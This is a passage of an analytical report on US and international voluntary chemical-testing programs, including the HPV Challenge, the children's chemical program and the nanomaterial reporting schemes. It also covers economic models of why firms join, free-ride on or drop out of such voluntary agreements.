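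The 3.5 million is a worst case that ignores all existing data, so it exaggerates how many animals the program's rules saved. The 127,000 is also uncertain because, where a sponsor had not replied to EPA, it includes the tests EPA had recommended, some of which may never have taken place.

No animal-protection group had helped plan the HPV Challenge. After protests from PETA and others, EPA wrote to participating companies in October 1999 with new guidelines. It told them to use existing data as far as possible, group related chemicals, and avoid animal tests when a validated alternative was reasonably available.

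Some of the tests that companies proposed or ran are hard to defend. The American Chemistry Council planned two fish tests on fuel oils even though it had fish data on similar products. The 2004 results fell within the range it had already reported, and it later cited two fish studies from 1998 that it had apparently overlooked. Producers of pine rosin tested it on fish after acknowledging that it barely dissolves in water. In other cases companies had good reasons not to test. The maker of butyllithium pointed out that the chemical reacts violently with air, moisture and animal tissue, and EPA agreed that nobody could usefully test it.

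For benzene phosphinic acid, the new test gave nearly the same safe dose as the old one, which supports the view that the new test was unnecessary. But animals in the new test received the chemical for twice as long, and nobody could be sure beforehand that longer exposure would make no difference.

The animal groups and Environmental Defense therefore made opposite demands of sponsors. A company that wanted to avoid a test could cite animal welfare even if its read-across was unsound. Both sides nevertheless thought EPA's guidelines were sensible and complained that the agency could not make companies follow them.

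### What EPA found in the final data

EPA published its first reviews of final data in 2007. Under the process described in EPA's *About HPV Chemical Hazard Characterizations*, a computer program first sorted the chemicals into three priority groups. EPA staff then evaluated the quality and completeness of each data set, identified any gaps, and described the hazards to health and the environment.

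By May 2008 EPA had posted 89 of these reviews and found gaps in 27 of them, or 30%. Denison (2008) counted them in *Environmental Defense Fund's Comments on ChAMP*, but EPA identified the gaps, so the 30% figure depends much less on his judgment than the grades do. He thought EPA had missed gaps in at least several more. A year later he reported that the share was still about 30%.

A rough estimate is that the program had produced complete data sets for about 750 chemicals by July 2007, or 35% of the 2,164 in scope. That total includes the 255 chemicals with agreed OECD reports. Sponsors had declared another 704 listed chemicals complete without such a report, and assuming 30% of those had gaps, about 490 were complete. The estimate could be fairly inaccurate, because EPA generally started with the highest-priority chemicals, and one review could cover a whole category in which only a few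 members lacked data.

The completed reviews did give EPA useful information. EPA rated roughly a quarter of the first 250 or so chemicals as a high hazard to human health, half as a moderate hazard, and a quarter as a low hazard. That is a reasonable result for a program that both critics and supporters described as a first screen.

EPA could not keep up with the work, however. It had agreed to review about 1,200 chemicals by the end of 2009. According to Denison, in *(How) Can ChAMP get back on track?*, it had covered only about 315 by May of that year. He blamed EPA's decision to start ranking chemicals by risk, which also required exposure data, before it had finished reviewing their hazards.

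Charles Auer, who had retired as head of EPA's toxics office in January 2009, replied in the comments on the post. He said that risk ranking was part of a US commitment to Canada and Mexico. He also argued that incomplete data could be enough for a first screening, and that OECD experts now talked more about "data needs" than about "data gaps". For instance, if a company can show that nobody is likely to come into contact with a chemical, one more toxicity test may not be worth doing.

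Denison answered that data gaps matter much more when EPA rates a chemical as a low concern than when the available data already show it is dangerous, because a dangerous chemical will get further attention anyway. He counted dozens of chemicals that EPA had rated as low priority and low hazard despite significant gaps. His is the better argument, since EPA planned no follow-up on low-priority chemicals and any missing studies would probably stay missing. By spring 2009, EPA had not begun any regulation to fill the gaps it had found, and instead encouraged companies to send more information voluntarily.

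### Who kept count

EPA and the chemical industry both promised to let the public follow the program's progress. The industry started a web-based tracking system and then abandoned it. EPA posted the sponsors' letters and plans, but people could not easily search or total them. The agency issued only two status reports, in 2001 and 2004.

Environmental Defense filled the gap with a spreadsheet listing every chemical, sponsor, plan and comment, which it updated 17 times in three years. The July 2007 figures come from this work. The best count of the industry's performance therefore comes from one of its critics, which is awkward, but Environmental Defense worked largely from documents that EPA had posted, and its total for sponsored chemicals agrees with EPA's.

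The database for the results was also late. EPA began serious work on it in mid-2004, more than five years after the launch, and opened it in April 2006. A year later it held data on 873 chemicals. Users could not easily tell initial data from final data, and different studies of the same effect reported their results in different units. EPA has since moved the HPV data to a newer database, ChemView.

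Most outside scrutiny came from three organizations. By 2004 Environmental Defense had commented on 89% of the posted plans, and two animal-welfare groups had commented on 62%. Everyone else together had commented on fewer than 3%. The right to comment was still useful, because it produced hundreds of detailed objections and no company could be sure its plan would go unread. But if Environmental Defense had lost interest or funding, most of the independent technical review would have disappeared.

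EPA and the industry both described the program as a success. EPA said in its 2004 report that participation had exceeded all expectations. That was a fair description of sponsorship, but few of the final data had arrived. By Denison's account, the American Chemistry Council went further, arguing that companies had possessed the necessary data all along and that the program had now closed the gap.

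The first claim is partly true. The 6,801 unpublished studies show that companies knew much more than the public record suggested, and PETA also thought the studies behind the HPV Challenge had overstated the shortage of data. But sponsors offered unpublished studies for only about a third of the data points, and much of the rest came from estimates they prepared for the program. The second claim was wrong in 2007, when 940 sponsored chemicals still had no final data.

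### The industry's own extension

The original list was based on 1990 production levels, and by 2002 more than 700 other chemicals had reached HPV volumes. EPA, Environmental Defense and the American Chemistry Council identified 574 that no existing program covered. In 2005 the industry said it would handle these itself through the Extended HPV Program. Companies were to sponsor the chemicals by December 2005 and submit data between 2006 and 2010.

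Environmental Defense had a mixed reaction to the announcement. It objected that companies might leave out parts of the base set based on their own use and exposure information, and that nothing guaranteed EPA or public review.

By July 2007 companies had sponsored 231 of the 574 chemicals, or 40%, compared with 88% in the original program. None of the data were public. By May 2008 Denison counted 15 data submissions, equal to less than 3% of the chemicals. The low number of submissions is less damning than the low sponsorship rate, because data were not all due until 2010, while the sponsorship deadline had long passed.

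EPA had hoped that the HPV Challenge would make testing routine for chemicals as they reached high volumes, but its later searches suggest that this did not happen. Among 235 chemicals that had reached high volumes by 1998, 49% had no public data on any of the six basic endpoints, and only 2% had data on all six. Among 286 that first reached those volumes in 2002, 58% had no such data. The original figures were 43% with no data and 7% with data on all six. Companies may have held unpublished studies on these chemicals too, but online databases had improved since 1998, so published studies should have been easier to find.

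The original program had no clear end, and sponsors were still occasionally sending EPA test plans and revisions more than a decade after it launched. Bishop and colleagues report that EPA also received some data under the extension, but that many global companies turned their attention to REACH, a European law, after it took effect in 2007. REACH was mandatory and required data on far more chemicals, and the companies hoped that the United States would accept the same data.

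## What happened in the programs for children's health and nanomaterials?

In the children's program, EPA asked for more demanding tests on seven of the 23 chemicals and received none. In the nanomaterials program, EPA contacted more than 150 companies, and four agreed to take part in new testing. Both programs were much smaller than the HPV Challenge, but they are better evidence of how companies respond to requests for new tests, because most of the HPV data came from old studies and estimates.

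### Three tiers of tests

Tier 1 of the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program used the same health tests as the HPV Challenge. Tier 2 added longer and more detailed studies, including a 90-day rodent study, studies of fertility and of development in the womb, and a test for damage to the immune system. Tier 3, the last tier, covered cancer and damage to the nervous system, including harm to the developing brain, an obvious concern in a program about children.

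A panel of scientific advisers had supported running all the tests as a single tier. EPA split them into several tiers because some participants at its public meetings wanted the harder tests only where simpler ones or exposure data raised concern, and because it wanted to make sure companies took part. The split could also spare animals. The drawback was that companies committed to one tier at a time, so a sponsor could find out what EPA wanted next before deciding whether to continue.

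For each tier, the sponsor submitted its data and its own assessment of the risk to children. For the first two tiers, it also said what further data it thought EPA needed. A panel of scientists from government, industry, universities and interest groups discussed the submission at a public meeting. EPA then decided whether to ask for the next tier, and the sponsor had four months to commit to it. If nobody sponsored a chemical, EPA promised only to "consider" a test rule.

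EPA chose chemicals that already had plenty of data so that the pilot would reach the harder tiers quickly. Thirty-five companies and ten consortia volunteered to sponsor 20 of the 23 chemicals.

### What happened to the 23 chemicals

By July 2011 the program was no longer operating. In that month EPA's Office of Inspector General (2011), the agency's internal watchdog, published *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals*, which traced every chemical:

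| Outcome | Number | Chemicals | EPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company sponsored it | 3 | Ethylene dibromide, chlorobenzene, m-dichlorobenzene | One was a pesticide, which TSCA does not cover, and companies no longer made the other two |
| Sponsor never sent Tier 1 data | 5 | p-Dichlorobenzene, ethylene dichloride, trichloroethylene, tetrachloroethylene, alpha-pinene | EPA stopped paying for the expert panels |
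| Sponsor sent Tier 1 data but EPA never made a decision | 2 | p-Dioxane, ethylbenzene | — |
| EPA needed no more data | 6 | Acetone, vinylidene chloride, methyl ethyl ketone, decane, undecane, dodecane | — |
| EPA asked for harder tests and the sponsor declined | 6 | Benzene, toluene, o-xylene, m-xylene, and the flame retardants pentaBDE and octaBDE | The maker was giving up the two flame retardants |
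| EPA sought a binding agreement to test and the sponsor promised to withdraw the chemical | 1 | The flame retardant decaBDE | — |

If EPA's explanation is right, the three chemicals without sponsors are weak evidence that companies were unwilling to sponsor chemicals. The explanation is a little odd, though, because when EPA chose the chemicals in December 2000, it recorded that companies had already committed to all three in the HPV Challenge, with work due to start in 2000 or 2001. Production may have ended soon afterwards.

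EPA is partly to blame for the five missing submissions. It paid for the first panels, then suspended the funding, and the remaining sponsors chose not to submit their assessments because they would have had to pay for the panels themselves. Money probably isn't the whole reason. Sponsors had promised to start their Tier 1 work by December 2001, and experts were still meeting on other chemicals in May 2007, according to *VCCEP Peer Consultation Pilot Chemicals*, a schedule from TERA, which ran the panels. The sponsors of ethylene dichloride included Dow, Occidental and Formosa Plastics, which could presumably have afforded a panel meeting.

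Even in the six successful cases, EPA had enough data to assess the chemicals' risks to children but had not done so by 2011. It had posted the sponsors' documents online without explaining them to parents. It had also done little to publicize the companies' contributions, which would not have encouraged other companies to volunteer.

### Leaving when the tests got harder

The seven refusals came from only a few sponsors, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent decisions would be. One consortium of 12 companies sponsored benzene, toluene and both xylenes. One company, now called Chemtura, sponsored pentaBDE and octaBDE and was one of the three companies behind decaBDE.

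EPA's *VCCEP Pilot Chemicals, Sponsors and their Status* lists Shell among the sponsors of five of the six chemicals that needed no more data. Shell also belonged to the consortium that declined further tests on benzene, toluene and the xylenes. ExxonMobil belonged to the same consortium and helped to sponsor methyl ethyl ketone, which needed no more data. Some of the companies that declined further tests therefore did cooperate in other cases, completing Tier 1 for several chemicals and finishing the program where EPA asked for nothing more.

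EPA had included the flame retardants because a Swedish study found rising levels of them in breast milk. Taking them off the market probably protected children more than another round of tests would have, so it would be unfair to count the withdrawals as plain failures. But the withdrawals left open how much harm the chemicals could do to people already exposed. In 2011 EPA was planning a test rule that would require the missing studies if any of the three stayed in commerce.

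Benzene, toluene and the xylenes are the clearest cases of companies dropping out, because EPA gave no explanation like the one for the flame retardants. EPA could have responded with a test rule but never issued one for any chemical in the program.

### Delays and missing chemicals

Both the sponsors and EPA were slow. The sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to send their Tier 1 data, about three years longer than EPA had expected. EPA took almost three years to decide what further data it needed on decaBDE. Panels reviewed ethylbenzene and p-dioxane in early 2007, and more than four years later EPA still had not told the sponsors whether it wanted more data.

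The program suggested times for carrying out each test but set no firm deadlines for submissions or for EPA's decisions. EPA pointed out that it could not enforce a timetable on sponsors in a completely voluntary program. That does not excuse EPA's own delays, which a deadline for the agency could have reduced.

The Inspector General also thought EPA had picked the wrong chemicals. The pilot left out phthalates, which manufacturers used in toys, because other agencies were already studying them. EPA planned to collect those agencies' findings within a year but received them four years later. The pilot also left out bisphenol A, common in baby bottles, because it was not in the monitoring data EPA used to select chemicals. EPA replied that in 2000 nobody had data showing which chemicals affected children more than adults. This is a fair defense of the original list, but the chemicals in the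 pilot were already well studied, so testing them could not fill the largest gaps.

EPA accepted the main criticism, agreeing that without a strong regulatory component the program "was not a successful model". It said the poor response on Tier 2 "revealed that relying on a voluntary process is not a viable strategy". In 2009 EPA was considering asking sponsors to commit to both upper tiers together, which would have removed one of the two points at which they could leave. No chemical had gone through the revised process by the time of the Inspector General's report.

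### Asking about nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have parts smaller than about 100 nanometers, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. At that size, a familiar substance can behave differently in the body or the environment. But EPA classified chemicals under TSCA by molecular identity, not size. Titanium dioxide was already on EPA's inventory, so a company could start selling titanium dioxide nanoparticles without filing a new-chemical notice.

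EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008 to find out what companies were making. In the Basic Program, it asked them to send any existing information within six months. In the In-Depth Program, it asked for volunteers to help plan and carry out new tests.

According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), staff tried to recruit more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by phone or in person, and gave presentations at over 30 meetings. By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. By December 8, 2008, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and another seven had promised to report.

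One company, Strem Chemicals, reported about half of the 123 nanomaterials in EPA's list of participants. Its entries include four kinds of sugar-coated gold nanoparticles and several versions of platinum and cobalt particles. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric together reported only 16.

Most submissions described a material's properties, its uses, and the company's precautions for handling it. Very few included a study of the material's toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Many companies claimed some of their information as confidential, and two would not let EPA publish their names.

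SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies agreed to join the In-Depth Program, all for carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles, but EPA had not yet begun discussing with them which tests to run. None of the four large companies above joined. EPA concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

EPA had more leverage over nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals, such as carbon nanotubes. It had received more than 50 compulsory notices for these since January 2005, and in some cases it required tests or limited how companies could use the material.

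### How much of the market did EPA hear about?

To estimate what it had missed, EPA compared the submissions with a sales catalog of nanomaterials and a research center's inventory of consumer products. Depending on the baseline, the program covered nearly everything or almost nothing:

| Baseline | Covered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nanomaterials that the OECD had chosen for testing | 12 | 86% | EPA |
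| About 91 existing chemicals probably sold in nanoscale form | 28 | 31% | EPA |
| The same 91, counting only submissions that showed commercial production | 15 | 16% | EPA |
| 234 existing chemicals in nanoscale form, for sale or research | 34 | 15% | EPA |
| More than 1,800 nanomaterials probably on the market | 123 | Under 7% | Denison |

EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the individual nanomaterials on the market. The Environmental Defense Fund publicized this estimate, saying companies had reported under 10% of "more than 1,000" materials. Denison first put the total at more than 1,600, then corrected it to more than 1,800.

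All the totals are rough, and some are probably too high. Nobody had checked that every product in the consumer inventory contained a nanomaterial, and the sources included cosmetics, which TSCA does not cover, and products from foreign suppliers. EPA treated a chemical in the sales catalog as commercial only if the catalog listed at least five forms of it, largely because materials listed in one or a few forms were likely to be made to order or sold only for research. EPA invited comments on this threshold and hoped to refine it.

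Counting chemicals instead of materials makes the program look better. A report on one size of titanium dioxide particle counts as covering titanium dioxide, even if companies sell dozens of other forms that may behave differently. The figure of 15 out of 91 is probably the fairest in the table because it compares commercial submissions with commercial chemicals, but it still somewhat overstates coverage because it counts chemicals. None of these figures measures safety testing, since a submission counted even if it contained no toxicity data.

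### Was the American program a success?

EPA wrote that the program "can be considered successful". In less than a year, the agency had learned a good deal about which nanomaterials companies were making and how they protected their workers. The submissions also helped EPA find several companies that should have filed new-chemical notices for carbon nanotubes or fullerenes. The coverage figures don't include this useful result.

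The Environmental Defense Fund replied in a press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), that EPA had "squandered precious time". In *Nano Confessions*, a blog post from the same month, Denison recalled that a broad group of advisers had urged EPA more than three years earlier to prepare compulsory reporting rules as a backstop and to limit the voluntary phase to six months. EPA had done neither. Denison was one of those advisers and had an interest in being proved right, but he took his main evidence from EPA's own report.

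Both sides agreed on most of the facts. EPA called the program a success because the agency had started with very little information, and the critics called it a failure because it had not supplied what EPA needed to judge safety. The critics had the stronger case, because the program's stated purpose was to give regulatory decisions a firmer scientific basis. EPA acknowledged in the same report that many gaps in the safety data remained, and said it would consider using its legal powers to fill them. It eventually made reporting compulsory.

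### The British scheme

EPA could have predicted much of this. Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had started a similar Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006. The minister responsible said it was critical that as many organizations as possible take part, and the chairman of the Nanotechnologies Industries Association welcomed the scheme, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

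By April 2007 Defra had six submissions, four from industry and two from universities. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that Defra expected more. Three more arrived by September 2007, and then none for at least two quarters. Defra rewrote its guidance, planned a letter reminding companies of the scheme's importance, and paid for a telephone survey of companies. Its staff recommended explaining the scheme's aims and data requirements more clearly, according to Technology Law Source (2008).

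The scheme closed in September 2008 with 11 submissions, nine of them from industry. Defra had sent its consultation document on the proposed scheme to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies, over three times the number of submissions (Defra, 2009).

The American program started 16 months after the British one, when the British total had stalled at nine submissions. EPA said it had learned from other countries that such programs needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. It got 29 participants in under a year, while Britain got 11 submissions in two years. But the United States had far more companies to ask, so the difference is weak evidence that EPA's design was better. Neither program persuaded many companies to produce new safety data, though the British one had only asked for information.

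### The OECD's nanomaterial tests

In November 2007, the OECD began a program to test a set of representative nanomaterials. Most of the sponsors were governments. The United States took a leading role on carbon nanotubes, fullerenes, silver and cerium oxide. Industry also took part through its advisory committee to the OECD. Sponsors were supposed to cover more than 50 properties and effects for each material and explain any they left out.

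The program produced much more data than the American and British schemes. The OECD published the results in 2015 as 11 dossiers, which it said contained more than 780 studies. Ten of the original 14 materials had a dossier, as did gold, which was added later. The other four, iron, carbon black, aluminum oxide and polystyrene, had none.

Hansen, Hjorth and colleagues (2017) found in *A Critical Analysis of the Environmental Dossiers from the OECD Sponsorship Programme* that the silver dossier addressed 85% of the listed topics on harm to wildlife, while the entries for two forms of silica addressed none. The sponsors did not explain in any dossier why they had left tests out, though the OECD's rules required them to.

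Hansen and colleagues also looked at how reliable the studies were. Only 21% had the top reliability rating and 23% the second. Of about 340 studies, nearly 150 had no rating at all, and only 16 were rated "not reliable". The dossiers' main problem was therefore missing documentation, which seems milder than Hansen and colleagues' conclusion that all the studies below the top two ratings were unreliable or impossible to rate. It was still a serious defect, because a regulator can't rely on a study without knowing how good it is.

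Some of the missing details were basic. Nanoparticles often clump together in water, which changes how much of the material reaches a fish or a water flea, so the OECD had recommended measuring the particles in the test water. Only a third of the silver studies and a quarter of the zinc oxide studies did this. For single-walled carbon nanotubes, one group of laboratories measured the physical properties of two products, while others tested toxicity partly on different products, so readers could not always tell what kind of nanotube had produced the toxicity results.

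*Digging below the surface* (2017) re-examined the silver dossier in response and, as its subtitle indicates, found "hidden quality" in it. Silver was the best-documented material in the program, so this defense may not extend to the others. In a separate review for three advocacy groups, the Institute of Occupational Medicine screened 11,500 pages of raw data and analyzed fullerenes, single-walled nanotubes and zinc oxide in detail. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the groups concluded that most of the information was of "little to no value" for regulatory risk assessment.

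The OECD had warned in a disclaimer attached to each dossier that neither the sponsors nor its working party had evaluated the data, and that nobody should use the dossiers to determine a nanomaterial's risks. It nevertheless announced the dossiers' publication under a headline about the "way forward for nanomaterial safety". Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, had already cited the OECD's preliminary conclusions of 2012 to argue that Europe needed no new law on nanomaterials.

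## Why do firms join, free-ride or drop out?

Economists say one of the main reasons companies volunteer is to avoid a new law, as Cefic hoped to do for nanomaterials. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analyzed such bargains with a single firm, which should agree if volunteering costs less than it can expect to lose by refusing. But in an industry with several firms, one company can refuse and still escape the law if enough others agree. Economists call this free-riding, because the company benefits from the other firms' efforts without sharing the cost.

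### A model with ten firms

Suppose an industry has ten identical firms. Volunteering costs each firm v = 3, and complying with a mandate costs each firm m = 10. At least k = 6 firms must join for the industry to meet its target. If they do, there is no mandate. If fewer join, the government imposes the mandate with probability p = 0.5, so every firm faces an expected cost of p × m, or 5.

Now suppose exactly six firms have joined. A member that left would save 3, but the industry would then miss its target and the firm would expect to lose 5, so it stays. The other four pay nothing, and joining would only cost them money.

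One firm's expected costs depend on how many of the other nine join:

| Other firms that join | Joining, p = 0.5 | Staying out, p = 0.5 | Joining, p = 0.2 | Staying out, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

These figures assume that volunteers spend their money even if the industry misses the target, and that the mandate gives them no credit for what they spent.

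At p = 0.5, a firm gains from joining only when exactly five others have joined. With seven members, any one could leave without consequences. It is also stable for no firm to join, because a lone volunteer would spend 3 and still face an expected cost of 5, for a total of 8. Full credit for earlier spending would reduce the total to 6.5, still more than the expected 5 from staying out.

At p = 0.2, the expected cost of a mandate falls to 2, so even a firm whose departure would end the agreement does better by leaving, and the agreement collapses. The break-even probability is v/m, or 30%. A government with a weak threat can still get an agreement by asking for less, since at p = 0.2 six firms would stay in a program that cost each of them less than 2.

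Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, derived similar results for pollution. In their simplest example, two firms each earn $100 and emit 10 units. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit, under which each firm would cut its emissions to 8 and keep $64. If one firm volunteers to cut to 6 and the other does nothing, the first keeps $84 and the second keeps $100, so both prefer this to the tax. Meeting the target this way costs $16, whereas it would cost $8 if each firm cut 2 units. For larger industries, they proved that the only stable group of volunteers that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax.

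They concluded that a voluntary agreement can succeed despite free-riding. They also expected some firms to join, since no firm is worse off when the industry meets the target. In the ten-firm example, the industry pays 18 instead of an expected 50. But the group of six could be formed in 210 ways, and every firm would rather be one of the four left out.

This optimism also depends on each member knowing that the program would fail if that member left. The HPV Challenge had several hundred participating companies, so few of them can have believed this. If a firm's departure makes missing the target only 10 percentage points more likely, the firm loses an expected 0.5 by leaving and saves 3.

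A government can avoid the problem by threatening only the firms that stay out. At p = 0.5, each firm then compares 3 with 5 regardless of what the others do, so all ten join. The HPV Challenge worked partly like this, because EPA's possible test rules would have covered orphan chemicals but not sponsored ones. Companies sponsored 88% of the chemicals in the Challenge but only 40% in the industry's own extension. A weaker threat could explain the drop, though by then companies were also occupied with REACH.

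The same comparison explains why firms drop out. If a program's first stage costs 3 and its second costs 8, a firm facing an expected loss of 5 will complete the first and refuse the second. This is consistent with the refusals in the children's program when EPA asked for harder tests. A firm can also free-ride by joining a program and then not doing the work. This is most tempting when the government counts promises, because the firm gets credit at once and may hope the threat fades before the data are due.

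### Three things that firms share

Test data on a chemical are useful to every company that makes it. In the HPV Challenge the results were public, so a company that had paid nothing could use them too. But each chemical had few potential free-riders, because only its makers had any use for the data.

An industry's reputation is shared much more widely. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant did. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) calls this a "reputational" commons and compares it to a shared fishing ground that any one user can spoil.

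Avoiding a regulation benefits every company it would have covered, even those the public has never heard of. A firm can therefore care a lot about one of these shared goods and little about another. For example, a steelmaker that sells chemicals as a by-product would be glad to avoid a testing rule, but probably loses few customers when chemical companies are unpopular.

### Splitting the cost of a test

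Companies that make the same chemical can form a consortium, agree on each member's share of the cost and submit one set of data. Suppose the tests cost $300,000 and three equal-sized companies make the chemical. If all three join, each pays $100,000. If one refuses, the other two pay $150,000 each and the third gets the data for nothing. If two refuse, the last company has to pay the full $300,000 or leave the chemical an orphan.

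A test rule that made all three contribute would bring the cost back to $100,000 each. A company whose rivals refuse to cooperate would then pay less under the mandate than by volunteering, so m would be smaller than v, contrary to the usual assumption. Some companies were in roughly this position. *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge* (Denison 2004) reports that for 11 chemicals, companies said a test rule was appropriate or necessary for sharing the burden. For another 29, companies had tried and failed to form a consortium, were still trying, or were willing to try.

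Existing data could cause the same problem. Denison noted that companies that had tested a chemical to register it as a pesticide might not want to publish the results, because competitors selling the chemical for other uses could then get the data without paying.

### Who made the orphan chemicals

At the start of 2004, 532 chemicals on the HPV Challenge's original list had no sponsor and no exemption. Denison concluded that companies had probably stopped making half of them at HPV levels. He counted 156 as likely orphans and another 103 as unclear.

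To find out why, he wrote to the chief executives of 202 companies that had reported making or importing 236 of the chemicals, and 110 companies replied. Their answers covered 249 combinations of company and chemical:

| Reason for not sponsoring | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Does not make or import it, or soon will not | 26% |
| Is only one of several makers, or a minor one | 20% |
| Believes the chemical or its use is safe, or needs no tests | 17% |
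| Is willing to work with others or accept a test rule | 15% |
| Believes the program does not cover it | 13% |
| Believes another sponsored chemical or category covers it | 12% |
| Believes it is no longer an HPV chemical | 9% |
| Intends to sponsor it or supply data | 6% |
| Makes it for another company, which should be responsible | 2% |
| Believes nobody can or should test it | 2% |

Some companies gave more than one reason. Denison generally took their factual claims at face value. He judged that 71 of the 249 answers justified not sponsoring the chemical and that 131 did not. He rejected "only one of several" as an excuse because companies could have shared the cost.

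The model predicts the second and fourth reasons, but they are a minority of the answers. Denison's letters also covered only about 1.8 companies per chemical on average, so many of these chemicals probably had one known maker, with no other company's tests to wait for. There may have been more makers than he could find. Environmental Defense complained in a press release, *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004), that many companies had kept their connection with particular orphans confidential. A better test of the model would compare sponsorship rates for chemicals with one maker and chemicals with several, but Denison surveyed only the makers of unsponsored chemicals.

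Koppers Industries made the most likely orphans, with 13, followed by United States Steel with 10. Both belonged to a group of companies producing chemicals from coal and coke ovens, many of which had stayed out of the HPV Challenge altogether. That fits the idea that companies on the edge of the chemical industry care less about its reputation. But neither company answered Denison's letter, so they may have had good reasons he never heard.

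BASF and Dow came next with eight each, and ExxonMobil's chemical company had six. Large, well-known firms were therefore free-riding too. But these three make many chemicals, so the orphans may be a small share of their output. Denison pointed out that many of the companies on his list had sponsored other chemicals, which suggests that they decided chemical by chemical whether to sponsor.

### Joining without an explicit threat

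EPA's 33/50 program asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It involved no testing, but it is useful evidence on who volunteers, because companies had to report their releases to the public Toxic Release Inventory whether or not they joined. EPA did not penalize companies for refusing to join or for dropping out.

EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 (13%) joined. Those that joined accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990, according to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008). A program can therefore cover most of a problem with a small minority of firms if the largest ones join. Dawson and Segerson cite a European survey that found the same pattern in agreements run through trade associations, where small and medium-sized firms did much of the free-riding.

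Innes and Sam studied 325 manufacturers, about half of which had joined the program, to find out why firms join. Of the participants, 42% had recently faced a Clean Air Act enforcement action, compared with 10% of non-participants. Size could explain some of this gap, because participants were much larger, with an average of 34,000 employees compared with 5,000, and larger firms have more plants to inspect. After controlling for size and other differences, a recent enforcement action still raised the likelihood of joining by about 12 percentage points.

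Innes and Sam argue that companies joined to get gentler treatment from inspectors. EPA had said that participation was "enforcement neutral", yet the share of participants' plants inspected each year fell slightly, from 32% before the program to 30% during it, while the share for non-participants rose from 25% to 28%. If a firm itself gains more from joining than joining costs, it should join whatever other firms do, and the free-rider problem disappears.

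The evidence that companies joined to head off new laws is weaker. Innes and Sam controlled for other factors and found that companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join. The result depends on those controls, because the raw averages point slightly the other way. A later study found that individual plants in such states were less likely to participate.

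EPA (1999) described the program's goals as "met and exceeded". Participants cut their releases by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while non-participants cut theirs by 43%. But GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that 40% of the reductions reported by then had happened before the program existed, and that 26% came from companies that had not joined. Two of the 17 chemicals were also due to be phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, though they made up less than 15% of the 1988 releases.

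Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining reduction the program caused. Innes and Sam found that it reduced pollution. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. EPA counted a whole company as a participant if a single plant took part, so the other plants could share the credit without doing anything. The study compared plants that had made their own commitments with plants that had not, and found that the commitments were not associated with lower releases. This is good evidence that a plant's commitment meant little, but weaker evidence about whether companies responded, because every plant in the sample belonged to a company that had joined, and head offices may have ordered cuts wherever they were cheapest.

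### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started its own program, Responsible Care, in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The trade association that later helped launch the HPV Challenge made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But the codes set no emission levels. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the program did not require anyone outside the company to check that assessment.

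King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name or brands.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than other companies, as one would expect if companies join to protect a shared reputation. They also tended to be dirtier. They worked in dirtier lines of business, and their plants polluted more than similar plants. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies had the most to gain from the cover that membership provided. They may also have had the most to learn from other members, or members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

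Members did not improve faster than non-members. After 1990 they improved more slowly relative to their sector, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, a result that held with the same control. Free-riding by members is one explanation, but King and Lenox also suggest that the program may have redirected public pressure toward non-members.

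*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a larger sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equaled roughly four years of normal decline.

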